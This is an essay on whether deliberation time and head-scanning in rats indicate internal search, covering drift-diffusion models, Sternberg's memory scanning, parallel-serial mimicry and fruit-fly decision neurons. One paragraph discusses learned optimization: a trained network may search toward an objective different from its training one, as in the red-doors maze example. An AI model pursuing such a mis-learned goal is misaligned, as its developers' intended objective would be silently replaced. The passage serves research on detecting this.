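# Deliberation time and vicarious trial and error as evidence of internal search

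## How the time taken to answer could reveal search

A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head toward one arm, then the other, before running on. Psychologists have called this behaviour vicarious trial and error since the 1930s, on the idea that the rat imagines trying the arms before it chooses one. The pause is consistent with that idea, but it could also occur if the rat imagined nothing and was slow to recognise where it was.

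Some systems choose by working out where different actions would lead, while others produce a response that earlier learning has attached to the situation. Both can act well, and their choices may look identical from the outside. This makes it hard to tell which process is at work when a person hesitates over a chess move or a computer program does better when it runs for longer. Because working out consequences takes time, researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning have treated the delay before an answer as evidence about how a system arrived at it. The evidence for search seems stronger if the delay grows when the problem requires looking further ahead.

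Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built this reasoning into a model of animal choice. In the model, a habit system responds quickly, while a goal-directed system searches a tree of possible consequences and takes time proportional to the number of branches it follows. They cite the rats' pauses as direct support. They also take the fact that rats pause less often after long training as a sign that control has passed from the goal-directed system to the habit system.

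### Search, plans and stored policies

The argument needs more precise terms than "thinking". *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a neural network that solves box-pushing puzzles, but its definitions also apply to rats. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a way of choosing that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. Because partial plans count, a chess player who gives up on a line after two moves has still searched.

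A stored policy is a learned mapping from situation to action that a system uses without working out consequences at the time of choice. In an animal, it is a habit. Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* describes the usual test for a habit, called devaluation. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. A heavily trained rat may keep pressing, because the learned link from lever to press contains no information about what the food is now worth. The test does not require measuring how long the rat takes to respond.

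Latency is the time, or the number of computational steps, a system takes to answer a problem after receiving it. Depth is the number of successive steps the system must consider to solve the problem. In a maze, depth is the number of forks between the start and end of a route.

Three claims about a slow answer are easy to confuse: that the system computes in series (one item at a time), that it holds a plan, and that it compares alternatives. A rat that recalls a memorised route, left then right then left, computes in series and holds a plan without comparing alternatives. Someone adding up a long column of figures computes in series without a plan of action. Search requires comparing alternatives, but not necessarily in series, since a system with enough hardware might weigh every arm of the maze at once.

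Published definitions of planning and search differ. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts under their influence. A network that drafted a single plan, detected a dead end and repaired the draft could meet that standard, but it would not have searched in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues, who require the system to choose among competing plans. The difference matters in practice because the two groups studied closely related puzzle-playing networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues saw something resembling parallel search, while Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare alternatives.

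Whether a trained AI system searches internally bears on what it might pursue. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training can produce a network that searches for good actions, and that the objective guiding this search may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In their toy example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red heads for red objects instead of the doors when the doors are blue. They define such a system by its internal structure, which may not be evident from its behaviour, so a measurable sign of search would be useful.

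### A maze in numbers

Suppose a maze forks into two arms, each arm forks into two more, and so on for *d* forks, after which the corridors end in different amounts of food. Suppose also that one mental step, from one place to the next, takes 100 milliseconds, a figure used only for illustration. Four ways of choosing the first turn then give four different latency curves.

An exhaustive search visits every place in the maze, one at a time. There are 2 places after the first fork, 4 after the second and 2^*d* after the last, and the sum is

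2 + 4 + … + 2^*d* = 2^(*d*+1) − 2.

Searching to depth 3 covers 14 places and takes 1.4 seconds. Searching to depth 5 covers 62 places and takes 6.2 seconds, so each extra level roughly doubles the time.

A faster method follows one imagined path to its end for each arm of the first fork and picks the arm whose path ended better. Modellers call such a path a rollout. Two rollouts of *d* steps take 2*d* steps, or 0.6 seconds at depth 3 and 1.0 second at depth 5. This method is less accurate because it checks only 2 of the 8 possible ends in the shallower maze and 2 of the 32 in the deeper one.

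Activity could instead spread through all the corridors at once, one level per step, which takes *d* steps, or 0.3 seconds and 0.5 seconds. Ponulak and Hopfield (2013), in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*, simulated such a wave for the simpler problem of finding the shortest way to a goal. Their network has 2,000 model place cells, neurons that each respond to one spot in the environment. The wave starts at the goal, and each cell fires once as the wave passes. The first front to reach a spot has taken the shortest route, and it changes the connections between cells so that they point back the way it came. The simulated animal then follows these connections to the goal.

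Last, a stored policy looks up the first turn in one step, whatever the depth.

| Depth | Exhaustive search | One rollout per arm | Parallel wave | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 1.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 6.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 10 | 204.6 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |

A real measurement would also include the time taken to see the fork and start moving. If that extra time is the same at every depth, it raises each curve without changing its shape. But it makes a single latency hard to interpret, since a pause of 0.6 seconds could be two rollouts at depth 3 or a stored answer after half a second of looking. The useful measurement is therefore how latency changes with depth.

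Even the whole curve cannot distinguish some candidates. The rollouts and the wave both give straight lines, and the rollouts' line is twice as steep if the step times are equal, but nobody has measured the step time independently. A wave that needs 200 milliseconds per step gives the same curve as two rollouts that need 100 milliseconds per step, an example of how parallel processes can mimic serial ones. Adding arms would help separate these two, because with *b* arms at each fork, one rollout per arm takes *bd* steps, while the wave still takes *d*. But a rat that recalls a memorised route one turn at a time also takes *d* steps, so its curve matches the wave's even though it compares nothing.

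The times in the first column double because each path is assumed to lead somewhere new. Daw points out that when paths rejoin, a thorough search can update the same limited set of places on every round, so its time grows in proportion to the number of places times the depth. Ten places and ten rounds take 100 steps, or 10 seconds, compared with 204.6 seconds in the table.

### From slowness to search

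Written out, the inference from a latency curve to search has four premises:

- Search takes steps.
- Steps take time.
- Deeper problems need more steps.
- Nothing else in the system slows with depth.

Someone who accepts all four premises and finds that latency rises with depth may conclude that the system searches. The premises about steps, unlike the one about everything else, together imply that a searching system will be slower on deeper problems. That prediction can fail even when the system is searching.

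It fails if the steps are fast enough, or if their cost does not depend on how far they reach. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, modelled people finding their way through small grid mazes. They assumed that a rollout of up to eight imagined moves costs 120 milliseconds whatever its length, against 400 for a real move. On that assumption, two rollouts in the forking maze take 0.24 seconds at depth 3 and the same at depth 5, and the latency curve is flat for a system that does compare alternatives. Thinking time in the model nevertheless rises with distance from the goal, because the trained network runs rollouts more often when it is far away. The rise comes from how often the network imagines a path, with no contribution from the path's length. (They also tried a version in which longer rollouts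 cost more.)

Parallel processing can shrink the delay too. A wave that crosses one level every 10 milliseconds would finish a maze of depth 5 in 50 milliseconds, a delay that ordinary variation in reaction times could easily hide. But parallel planning can also be slow. *Scale-Free Navigational Planning by Neuronal Traveling Waves* (Khajeh-Alijani, Urbanczik and Senn, 2015) models repeated waves that spread from the goal, and treats the time they take to settle as an estimate of how long the animal waits before it sets off. A rat that planned this way would pause at the fork without considering the arms one by one.

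Parallel search saves time but needs more hardware, because the wave requires a unit for every place. A forking maze of depth 20 has about 2.1 million places. Daw notes that no brain could devote a neuron to each chess position, and concludes that large problems probably force some serial processing. If that is right, latency should be better evidence of search in problems with very many possible states than in laboratory mazes with a handful of forks, where much of the animal work takes place.

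A system may also finish its search before the problem appears. It can explore its options at rest, store the results and look them up later. Daw suggests that the brain may do something like this when it replays earlier routes between trials or during sleep. A short latency would then correctly indicate that the system was not searching when it chose, but could wrongly suggest that its stored policy was formed without search. Keramati and colleagues concede that the delay their model depends on would disappear if evaluation were done in advance, or if a network settled on the values of all the actions together. They propose checking for the delay by measuring reaction times at the choice point both when behaviour is goal-directed and when it is habitual. The test need not be circular, because devaluation can distinguish the two kinds of behaviour without using reaction times.

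Practice also makes deliberation time harder to interpret. In the simulations by Keramati and colleagues, deliberation time falls to zero after roughly a hundred trials, as habit takes over. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a more gradual change. Stored estimates become more accurate and the agent builds a shallower search tree, so it spends less time planning. On this account, a practised rat that barely pauses may still be searching, but not as far ahead.

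In all of these cases, search leaves little or no delay. Inferring search from an observed delay requires the premise that nothing except search makes answers slower as depth increases. Without that premise, the argument is invalid, because it has the form "search would make this slow; this is slow; therefore search". Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, call the corresponding step in psychology "reverse inference". A theory predicts that automatic choices will be fast, and researchers then label a choice automatic because it was fast.

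One of their experiments shows how that goes wrong. They asked 25 people to make 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1, but the type of choice made no detectable difference to the time once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other. People choose faster when they clearly prefer one option, and the divisions on offer happened to favour the selfish one, which people chose 64% of the time. Without that adjustment, the times might have suggested that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes deliberation.

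Depth could introduce the same confound. If the arms of a deeper maze are harder to tell apart, a rat that adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold will take longer to choose between them, even if it never looks ahead. Deeper mazes may also contain more to look at or be less familiar. An experimenter can try to match mazes on these factors, but the premise covers everything else in the system, including causes that nobody has thought to match.

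The difficulty is sharper because closely matched options also slow down a system that really does search. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, the habit system keeps an estimate of each action's value together with a measure of its own uncertainty. The animal deliberates about an action only if

expected gain from knowing its true value > *R̄* × *τ*,

where *R̄* is the average reward per unit of time and *τ* is the time that deliberation takes. A rat that normally earns 0.2 pellets a second should not spend 1.5 seconds thinking unless it expects to gain more than 0.3 of a pellet. When two options have nearly equal values, the habit system cannot settle which is better, the expected gain stays high, and the animal goes on deliberating even after long training. So slow choices between close options are what this model predicts, and they are also what Krajbich and colleagues would expect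 from a single process with no separate search system.

Keramati and colleagues apply their model to reaction times from other researchers' experiments. The model reproduces the finding that people take longer to respond when there are more possible responses, and that this effect fades with practice. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that a habit system alone, in which the options compete until one wins, might also reproduce these reaction times. They argue for a goal-directed system because people in these experiments have verbal instructions and answer correctly from the start, before any habit could form. This argument depends on accuracy, since the reaction times fit both accounts.

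## Slow answers that need no serial search

Researchers usually model a contest between options, like the one that Keramati and colleagues could not rule out, as a build-up of noisy evidence. They can then calculate how much longer a hard choice should take than an easy one if there is no look-ahead. Parallel processing can also produce the same steady rise in response times with the number of items as a process that handles them one by one. Rising times therefore do not establish that a system works in series, let alone that it searches.

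### Adding up noisy evidence

Imagine a system that has to choose between left and right. At each moment it receives a noisy signal about which is better and adds that signal to a running total, *x*. It goes right when the total reaches an upper bound, +*A*, and left when the total reaches a lower bound, −*A*. Psychologists call this the drift-diffusion model. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves toward the correct bound, and *σ* measures the noise. In a short interval d*t*, the total changes by

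d*x* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*,

where d*W* is a random nudge with mean zero and variance d*t*. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two formulas that matter here:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*Av*/*σ*²))

mean decision time = (*A*/*v*) · tanh(*Av*/*σ*²)

The function tanh stays close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. With strong evidence, the decision time is therefore roughly *A*/*v*, the distance to the bound divided by the speed. With no evidence, it is *A*²/*σ*², the time noise alone takes to reach a bound.

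With *A* and *σ* set to 1, a drift of 2 gives a mean decision time of 0.48 and an accuracy of 98%. Reducing the drift to 0.5 raises the mean time to 0.92 and lowers accuracy to 73%. The time nearly doubles, although the system runs the same process in both cases and never represents what would happen after the turn.

Slowing down in this way is efficient. Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed a step-by-step version of the rule during the Second World War, and for any given error rate it needs the fewest samples on average. Bogacz and colleagues explain that the drift-diffusion model shares this property, so no other rule reaches the same accuracy faster. Even a system that cannot plan should therefore take longer over close calls when its inputs are noisy. On a single trial, the total may also approach one bound, fall back and cross the other. If an animal's head followed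 the running total, it would turn one way and then the other before the animal moved off.

### A depth effect from stored values

This model can imitate an effect of depth only if the evidence gets weaker as problems get deeper. Stored values can provide such evidence because learning systems commonly discount delayed rewards. Food *d* steps away might count for 0.8^*d* of its full value, for example. If the food at the ends of two routes differs by a fixed amount, the difference between the routes' stored values at the first fork then shrinks with every added step. Suppose the drift is proportional to that difference, with *v* = 2 · 0.8^*d*, and keep *A* = *σ* = 1. The last column of the table shows the results if the system instead widens its bounds on deeper problems by just enough to hold its accuracy at 96%.

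| Depth | Drift | Mean time, fixed bounds | Accuracy, fixed bounds | Mean time, accuracy held at 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 89% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 84% | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 79% | 3.43 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 61% | 32.0 |

With fixed bounds, the time rises by about half between depth 1 and depth 5. The system only reads two stored values and waits for the noise to average out. A researcher who saw only the times might conclude that it was looking further ahead in the deeper mazes.

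The fixed-bound curve flattens because the mean time can never exceed *A*²/*σ*², which is 1 here. The search procedures in the maze example have no such ceiling. But the ceiling disappears if the system requires more evidence on deeper problems. In the last column, the time grows by a factor of 1.56 (1/0.8²) with each level. With a discount of about 0.71 instead of 0.8, it would double with each level, as the time for exhaustive search roughly does in a maze of two-way forks. Mixing depths unpredictably makes this explanation less likely because the system cannot set its bounds before the trial begins, though it could still adjust them once the problem appears.

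Accuracy offers a better check. In *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving when only some of the dots moved together and the rest jumped about at random. They assumed that the drift is proportional to motion strength (the proportion of dots moving together) and that strength affects nothing else in the model. The accuracy curve then largely determines the response-time curve. At the strength where people are right 75% of the time, their mean response time should lie 91% of the way from their fastest to their slowest. The strength that puts response time halfway between its extremes should be about 3.5 times the strength that puts accuracy halfway between chance and perfection. Other models predict other ratios, so the data could have contradicted this one. Palmer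 and colleagues found the close coupling between accuracy and response time that the model requires.

The same check could apply to maze depth. If a rat took twice as long in deeper mazes but made no more mistakes, accumulation with fixed bounds would explain the result poorly, and either search or a higher bound would explain it better. If time and accuracy changed together as the formulas require, accumulation would fit well, but that would not show what the rat was accumulating.

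### Fruit flies and a simulated robot

DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck (2014), in *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila*, found the same pattern in fruit flies. They trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour, then let each fly choose between that concentration and another, delivered from opposite ends of a narrow chamber. The closer the two concentrations, the longer the flies took and the more mistakes they made, in quantitative agreement with a drift-diffusion model. DasGupta told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Oxford research finds that fruit flies think before acting*) that the flies took from 1.5 seconds on easy choices to 3 seconds on hard ones.

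The University of Oxford titled its press release *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014). Whether accumulating evidence counts as thinking depends partly on how the word is defined, but it is not search in the sense used here. The choice has only one step, so the flies that took longer cannot have been looking further ahead.

Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, later traced the delay to particular cells by recording from a group of about 160 of the fly brain's roughly 100,000 neurons. Signals about the odour reach these cells as small jumps in voltage, and a cell fires once 4 to 30 of them add up to about 8 millivolts. The voltage rises steeply when the difference in concentration is large, but slowly and unevenly when it is small. The average delay before the first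 spike predicted the flies' decision times at every level of difficulty.

To make that comparison, Groschner and colleagues had to subtract about 1.3 seconds, mostly walking time, from each reaction time. If the same figure applies to the times DasGupta quoted, the decision took about 0.2 seconds on easy choices and 1.7 on hard ones, a ratio of about eight. The raw times differ only by a factor of two, so including time spent on other things can badly distort a ratio of latencies.

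Flies with a mutation in the gene *FoxP* are even slower on hard choices. DasGupta compared accumulation to a bucket filling with water, and suggested that the mutation either reduces the flow or makes the bucket leak. Groschner and colleagues found that it makes the bucket leak. Without working *FoxP*, the neurons received normal inputs but had nearly twice the usual density of a potassium current, which drains away each small jump in voltage before the next arrives. Disabling the channel that carries this current in these neurons restored normal reaction times.

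Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, then made the neurons sensitive to light and gave each fly a single 25-millisecond pulse of red light as it entered the zone where the odours met. At the most important settings, the pulse raised the voltage by a few millivolts at most, too little to make a cell fire. Easy choices hardly changed. Hard choices became faster but slightly less accurate, as though the bound had moved closer. The pulse had no such effect when a different class of neurons was made light-sensitive. Since a brief pulse at the start still affected a later choice, the cells were probably storing the sum. This is much stronger evidence than a fitted curve, and it traces the slowness to a process that involves no look-ahead.

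The flies reproduce the delay, and a simulated robot reproduces the turning from side to side. In *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role … of Vicarious Trial-And-Error*, Matsuda, Hubert and Ikegami (2014) ran a model robot along a corridor that ended in a left and a right turn, with a reward down one arm and a punishment down the other. A touch cue at the junction indicated the rewarded side, which changed every five trials. A neural network linked the robot's sensors to its motor, and a simple rule strengthened a connection when activity at one end coincided with a change at the other.

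This rule can produce two routes from sensing to action. One steers the robot toward where it last found the reward, and the other toward the side the cue indicates. When the reward moves, the two routes steer the robot in opposite directions. In four of the robots, the back-and-forth turning peaked on the sixth or seventh trial, just after the first switch, and later declined, much as vicarious trial and error declines in rats. Two robots with only the connections they needed for the task showed little of this turning.

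Matsuda and colleagues also link the turning to chaotic activity in the network, in which tiny differences grow quickly. They estimated this from 15 to 150 data points per trial, whereas a standard demonstration uses 500 to 5,000, so the role of chaos is less certain than that of the conflict between the two routes.

Those four robots reached the reward less often when Matsuda and colleagues blocked the turning. They think turning helps because it varies what the robot senses and so keeps the network learning. This result does not require deliberation, though many people would take it as a sign of deliberation if a rat did worse when prevented from looking around. Matsuda and colleagues see a resemblance to deliberation because the turning appears under uncertainty and goes with behaviour that keeps adapting, but they concede that it is hard to say the robots deliberated. The robots did not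 search by the definition used here, since the network never generates a route or predicts where one would lead. The robot is also limited as a model of rats because it moves forward at a constant speed and cannot stop, so it shows the scanning without the pause.

### Samples drawn from memory

Moving dots supply new evidence every moment, so it makes sense to add it up. Many other slow choices provide no such stream of evidence. In a typical experiment, people rate snacks and later choose between pairs of them. Both snacks are in full view from the start, yet people take longer to choose when they rated the two similarly, and the drift-diffusion model fits both their choices and their response times. If each snack simply had a stored value, there would be no obvious reason to accumulate evidence.

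Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, suggest that the samples come from memory. Someone choosing between two snacks might recall how one tasted, remember that the other is fattening, or imagine eating each of them, and each thought shifts the running total. Many memories may become available at once, but they argue that memories must still affect the total one at a time, because only a narrow channel leads to the neurons that hold it. They think a single retrieval may take about 100 milliseconds, so a one-second choice would have to involve several retrievals or a good deal of time spent on something else.

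Their main link between judgements about dots and choices between snacks is an experiment in which monkeys watched a sequence of shapes. Over tens of thousands of trials, the monkeys had learned how strongly each of eight shapes favoured one target or the other. As each shape appeared, neurons in the parietal cortex changed their firing by an amount that reflected the shape's learned weight. The monkey has to retrieve that weight from memory, because a pentagon is not in itself evidence for anything.

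This brings accumulation closer to search, but how close depends on what the system retrieves. A learned weight attached to a shape is the kind of thing a stored policy contains, and adding up several weights involves no prediction. Imagining how each snack would taste, however, does predict an outcome. A system that imagined a route down each arm of a maze, scored it and added the score to a running total would be searching, and the drift-diffusion formulas could still describe its timing. Accumulation would then be the part of the search that compares the options, so a good fit to the model does not count against search.

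Some evidence suggests that memory contributes to simple choices. *What Are Memories For?* (Biderman, Bakkour and Shohamy, 2020) describes patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a region that memory for events depends on. Their choices between foods agree with their earlier ratings, but the patients take much longer to choose. They may retrieve poorer samples, which would lower the drift and lengthen the decision. But if memory retrieval normally takes up the time, people who retrieve less might equally be expected to choose faster. The finding is therefore clearer evidence that memory plays a role than that people sample one memory after another.

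Shadlen and Shohamy call their proposal speculative. They accept that many decisions rest on habit, on one sample, or on several samples that the brain gathers in parallel and combines quickly. They also remark that most people who use these models have either assumed that processing is sequential or inferred it from long decision times. Inferring it from long decision times repeats the reverse inference to which this theory was supposed to be an alternative.

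### Scanning a list and turning a shape

Two experiments did more than most to persuade psychologists that response times could reveal mental steps. In the first, Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed people a list of one to six digits and then a test digit. People pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not. Their response times were about 400 milliseconds plus about 38 milliseconds for each digit on the list. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones in series, at 25 to 30 symbols a second.

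Baylor University's *Lab 4. Searching Short-Term Memory*, a student manual, gives the usual reasoning for serial search. If people checked all the digits at once, a list of five should take no longer than a list of one. If they checked them one at a time, each extra digit should add a fixed amount of time. The times rose with list length, so by this reasoning people must check the digits one at a time.

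Sternberg also found that each extra digit added the same time, about 38 milliseconds, to yes and no answers. Someone who stopped at the first match would check, on average, (*n* + 1)/2 of the *n* digits before answering yes, but all *n* before answering no, so each extra digit would add only about 19 milliseconds to yes answers. Sternberg therefore proposed that people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit. This saves time if comparing digits is quick and checking whether any of them matched is slow, because people then check only once, at the end.

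In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined face to face. The adults judged whether the two drawings showed the same object. Half the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and the rest showed mirror images, which no rotation could align. For matching pairs, the time to answer rose linearly from about 1 second when the objects had the same orientation to more than 4 seconds when they were 180 degrees apart, a rate of roughly 60 degrees a second. Times were similar whether the object had turned in the plane of the page or in depth, although a turn in depth changes the drawing far more. The obvious interpretation is that people imagine the solid object turning and have to take it through the angles in between.

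Neither experiment involves search in the sense used here, although psychologists often describe Sternberg's task as a memory search. Sternberg's participants compared symbols and had no actions to plan or outcomes to predict. If Shepard and Metzler are right about rotation, their participants carried out a gradual computation on one object, which resembles following a remembered route more than comparing two. The straight-line increases in response time in both experiments became the model for inferring internal steps from latency. That inference is more modest than inferring search, but even it is uncertain because the straight lines have an alternative explanation.

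The drift-diffusion model could reproduce either line. When errors are rare, its decision time is close to *A*/*v*, so if the drift were inversely proportional to the angle between two shapes, decision time would rise almost in proportion to the angle. According to Shadlen and Shohamy, the psychologist Roger Ratcliff used diffusion models to explain response times in tasks like Sternberg's, where people judge whether an item belonged to a memorised set. In his account, the gradual process is forming the decision, not retrieving the memory.

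### How parallel processing copies serial timing

The student manual's prediction of a flat line holds only if each check takes a fixed time and checking five items at once is no harder than checking one. The psychologist James Townsend showed how much such predictions depend on assumptions like these in *A Note on the Identifiability of Parallel and Serial Processes* (1971).

Suppose a serial system checks *n* items one after another, and each check takes a random time that follows an exponential distribution with rate *λ*. A check in progress is then equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been running. The mean time is 1/*λ* per item and *n*/*λ* for the whole list.

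Now take a parallel system that starts on all the items at once but has a fixed amount of capacity to share among them. While *k* items remain, each one gets an equal share and finishes at rate *λ*/*k*. The rate at which some item or other finishes is the sum of these:

*k* × (*λ*/*k*) = *λ*.

So the wait for the next item to finish has the same distribution as in the serial system. When an item finishes, its share of the rate goes to the remaining items, so the total rate stays at *λ* and every later wait matches too. The two systems therefore have the same distribution of finishing times, not only the same mean, and no number of trials would reveal a difference.

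Parallel processing leaves its own mark only if capacity grows with the number of items. If every item finishes at the full rate *λ* however many others there are, the mean time until the last one finishes is

(1/*λ*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

The first of *n* items finishes quickly because any of them might be first. Once only one item is left, it takes another 1/*λ* to finish. The table uses 38 milliseconds for 1/*λ*, to match Sternberg's slope, and omits the base time.

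| Items | Serial | Parallel, fixed total capacity | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 152 ms | 79 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 228 ms | 93 ms |

Even with unlimited capacity, response time rises with list length, because a longer list is more likely to include one slow item. But each item adds less time than the one before, from 19 milliseconds for the second to about 6 for the sixth. Sternberg's straight line is therefore evidence against a parallel system with unlimited capacity, at least if people wait for every comparison to finish, but not against one with fixed capacity.

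Townsend's result has fairly limited consequences for search when the items are routes through a maze instead of digits. A system that evaluates six routes at once and chooses among them is still searching. The result makes it unsafe to infer from a straight-line increase in response time that the system evaluates the routes one by one, but it leaves open whether the system compares them at all. This matters most to anyone looking for the steps inside a brain or a network, because they could fail to find separate, successive evaluations even though the comparison is real.

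### Slowing two things separately

Changing the number of items changes everything at once. A better design changes how long each item takes, separately. James Townsend and Georgie Nozawa (1995), in *Spatio-temporal Properties of Elementary Perception*, developed a test of this kind for two items, each of which the experimenter can make quick or slow to process. That gives four conditions, and the useful quantity is a contrast between their mean times:

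contrast = (both slow) − (only first slow) − (only second slow) + (both quick).

Suppose each item takes 100 milliseconds when it is quick and 200 when it is slow. A serial system that must finish both takes 200 milliseconds when both are quick, 300 when one is slow and 400 when both are slow. The delays add, so the contrast is 400 − 300 − 300 + 200 = 0. A parallel system that must finish both waits for the slower one, so it takes 100 milliseconds when both are quick and 200 in the other three conditions, and its contrast is −100. A parallel system that can answer as soon as either item is done takes 200 milliseconds when both are slow and 100 otherwise, so its contrast is +100.

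Townsend and Nozawa's version uses the whole distribution of times. At each moment after a trial starts, the researcher calculates the proportion of trials still unfinished in each condition and combines the four proportions in the same way. The mean contrast cannot distinguish a serial system that stops at the first item from one that completes both, because it is zero in either case. In the full distribution, the contrast is zero at every moment if the system stops at the first item. If it completes both, the contrast dips below zero and then rises above it by an equal amount. The test can therefore detect the kind of exhaustive processing that Sternberg had to infer from two equal slopes.

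The method assumes selective influence, which means that making one item slower must not affect how long the other takes. A parallel system whose items share capacity violates this assumption. Suppose the system divides a fixed pool of capacity equally between unfinished items, and that with the whole pool a quick item would take 100 milliseconds and a slow one 200. Two quick items finish together after 200 milliseconds. With one of each, the quick item finishes at 200 and the slow one, which then gets the full pool, at 300. Two slow items finish at 400. These are the same times as the serial system's, so the contrast is zero. Selective influence fails here because slowing the first item delays the finish of a slow second item from 300 milliseconds to 400.

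Researchers can check for some violations. For example, slowing an item should never make responses faster at any point in the response-time distribution, so a speedup would be a warning. The shared pool in this example passes this check, so passing does not rule out a violation. The standard predictions also assume that people make few errors, since a wrong answer may come from a process that stopped early.

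To apply the test to an animal at a fork, an experimenter would make the left arm harder to evaluate, then the right arm, then both. If the animal evaluates the arms in turn, the two delays should add. If it evaluates them at once and independently, and needs both results, the combined delay should be less than the sum. But if the animal accumulates the difference between two stored values, it keeps a single running total, and blurring its information about either arm affects that total. Selective influence then fails. To interpret the result, the experimenter would already need some reason to think that the animal evaluates the arms separately.

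## Hesitation and head-scanning at choice points

Rats hesitate at choice points in a maze and look at each arm separately, which is one reason to suspect that they evaluate each arm separately. Robert Yerkes had noticed this hesitation by 1907, and Evelyn Gentry wrote her master's thesis on it in 1930. Miles (2023), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal regulation of flexible decision updating during memory-guided learning*, credits Gentry and Karl Muenzinger with the name vicarious trial and error (VTE).

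Muenzinger and Gentry reported the behaviour in a 1931 study of rats learning to tell tones apart, and Muenzinger surveyed it more fully in 1938. Rats showed more vicarious trial and error while they were learning, and the more efficient learners tended to show more of it. Edward Tolman had described the same hesitation in 1926 and likened it to conscious awareness. He reasoned that an outcome can count for or against an action only if the animal represents the outcome before it acts.

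Matsuda and colleagues describe one of Tolman's experiments, in which rats chose between a black door with a reward behind it and a white door with nothing. The rats moved their heads from door to door more often as learning began, and less often once their performance settled. Johnson, Varberg and colleagues (2012), in *The hippocampus and exploration*, divide the pattern Tolman described into three phases. At first, rats choose at random and do not scan. They then scan often as their choices improve, and stop when they choose almost perfectly. According to Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, Tolman also found that the scanning came back when the discrimination became harder.

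A rat needs some idea of the outcomes before it can imagine them, so the absence of VTE at the very start fits Tolman's interpretation. The later rise and fall in VTE is less informative, because a rat that was still learning which door was which would also look back and forth until it knew.

### How researchers score VTE

Early observers judged head movements by eye. The most common measure now comes from A. David Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. An overhead camera records the position of a light on the rat's head 60 times a second, and software calculates the direction *φ* in which the head is moving. The score for one pass through the choice point is the total change in direction:

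IdPhi = Σ |*φ*ₜ − *φ*ₜ₋₁|.

A rat that curves smoothly into the right arm turns its head about 90 degrees. If it first swings its head 60 degrees to the left and then 150 degrees back to the right, it ends up facing the same way, but the total is 210 degrees. The measure tracks head movement, so a rat that moved only its eyes would add nothing to its score.

Researchers usually convert these totals to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below that session's average. This removes overall differences between rats and between sessions, so a rat that hesitated on every lap would have the same average score, zero, as one that never hesitated.

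In some mazes, turning scores fall into two clear groups, and a threshold between them separates VTE from ordinary passes. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, found two such groups at the first fork of their maze. In other mazes the groups overlap. Miles, Kidder and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, compared the turning score with human judgement on 828 passes by rats in a plus-shaped maze. Four trained raters marked a pass as VTE if the rat seemed to look at least once toward the arm it did not choose. Their average agreement was above 90% in every session, and the researchers discarded passes that split the raters two against two. The raters labelled 142 passes, about one in six, as VTE. Those passes had turning scores roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation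 higher than the rest, but the overlap was too large for the score alone to sort them reliably.

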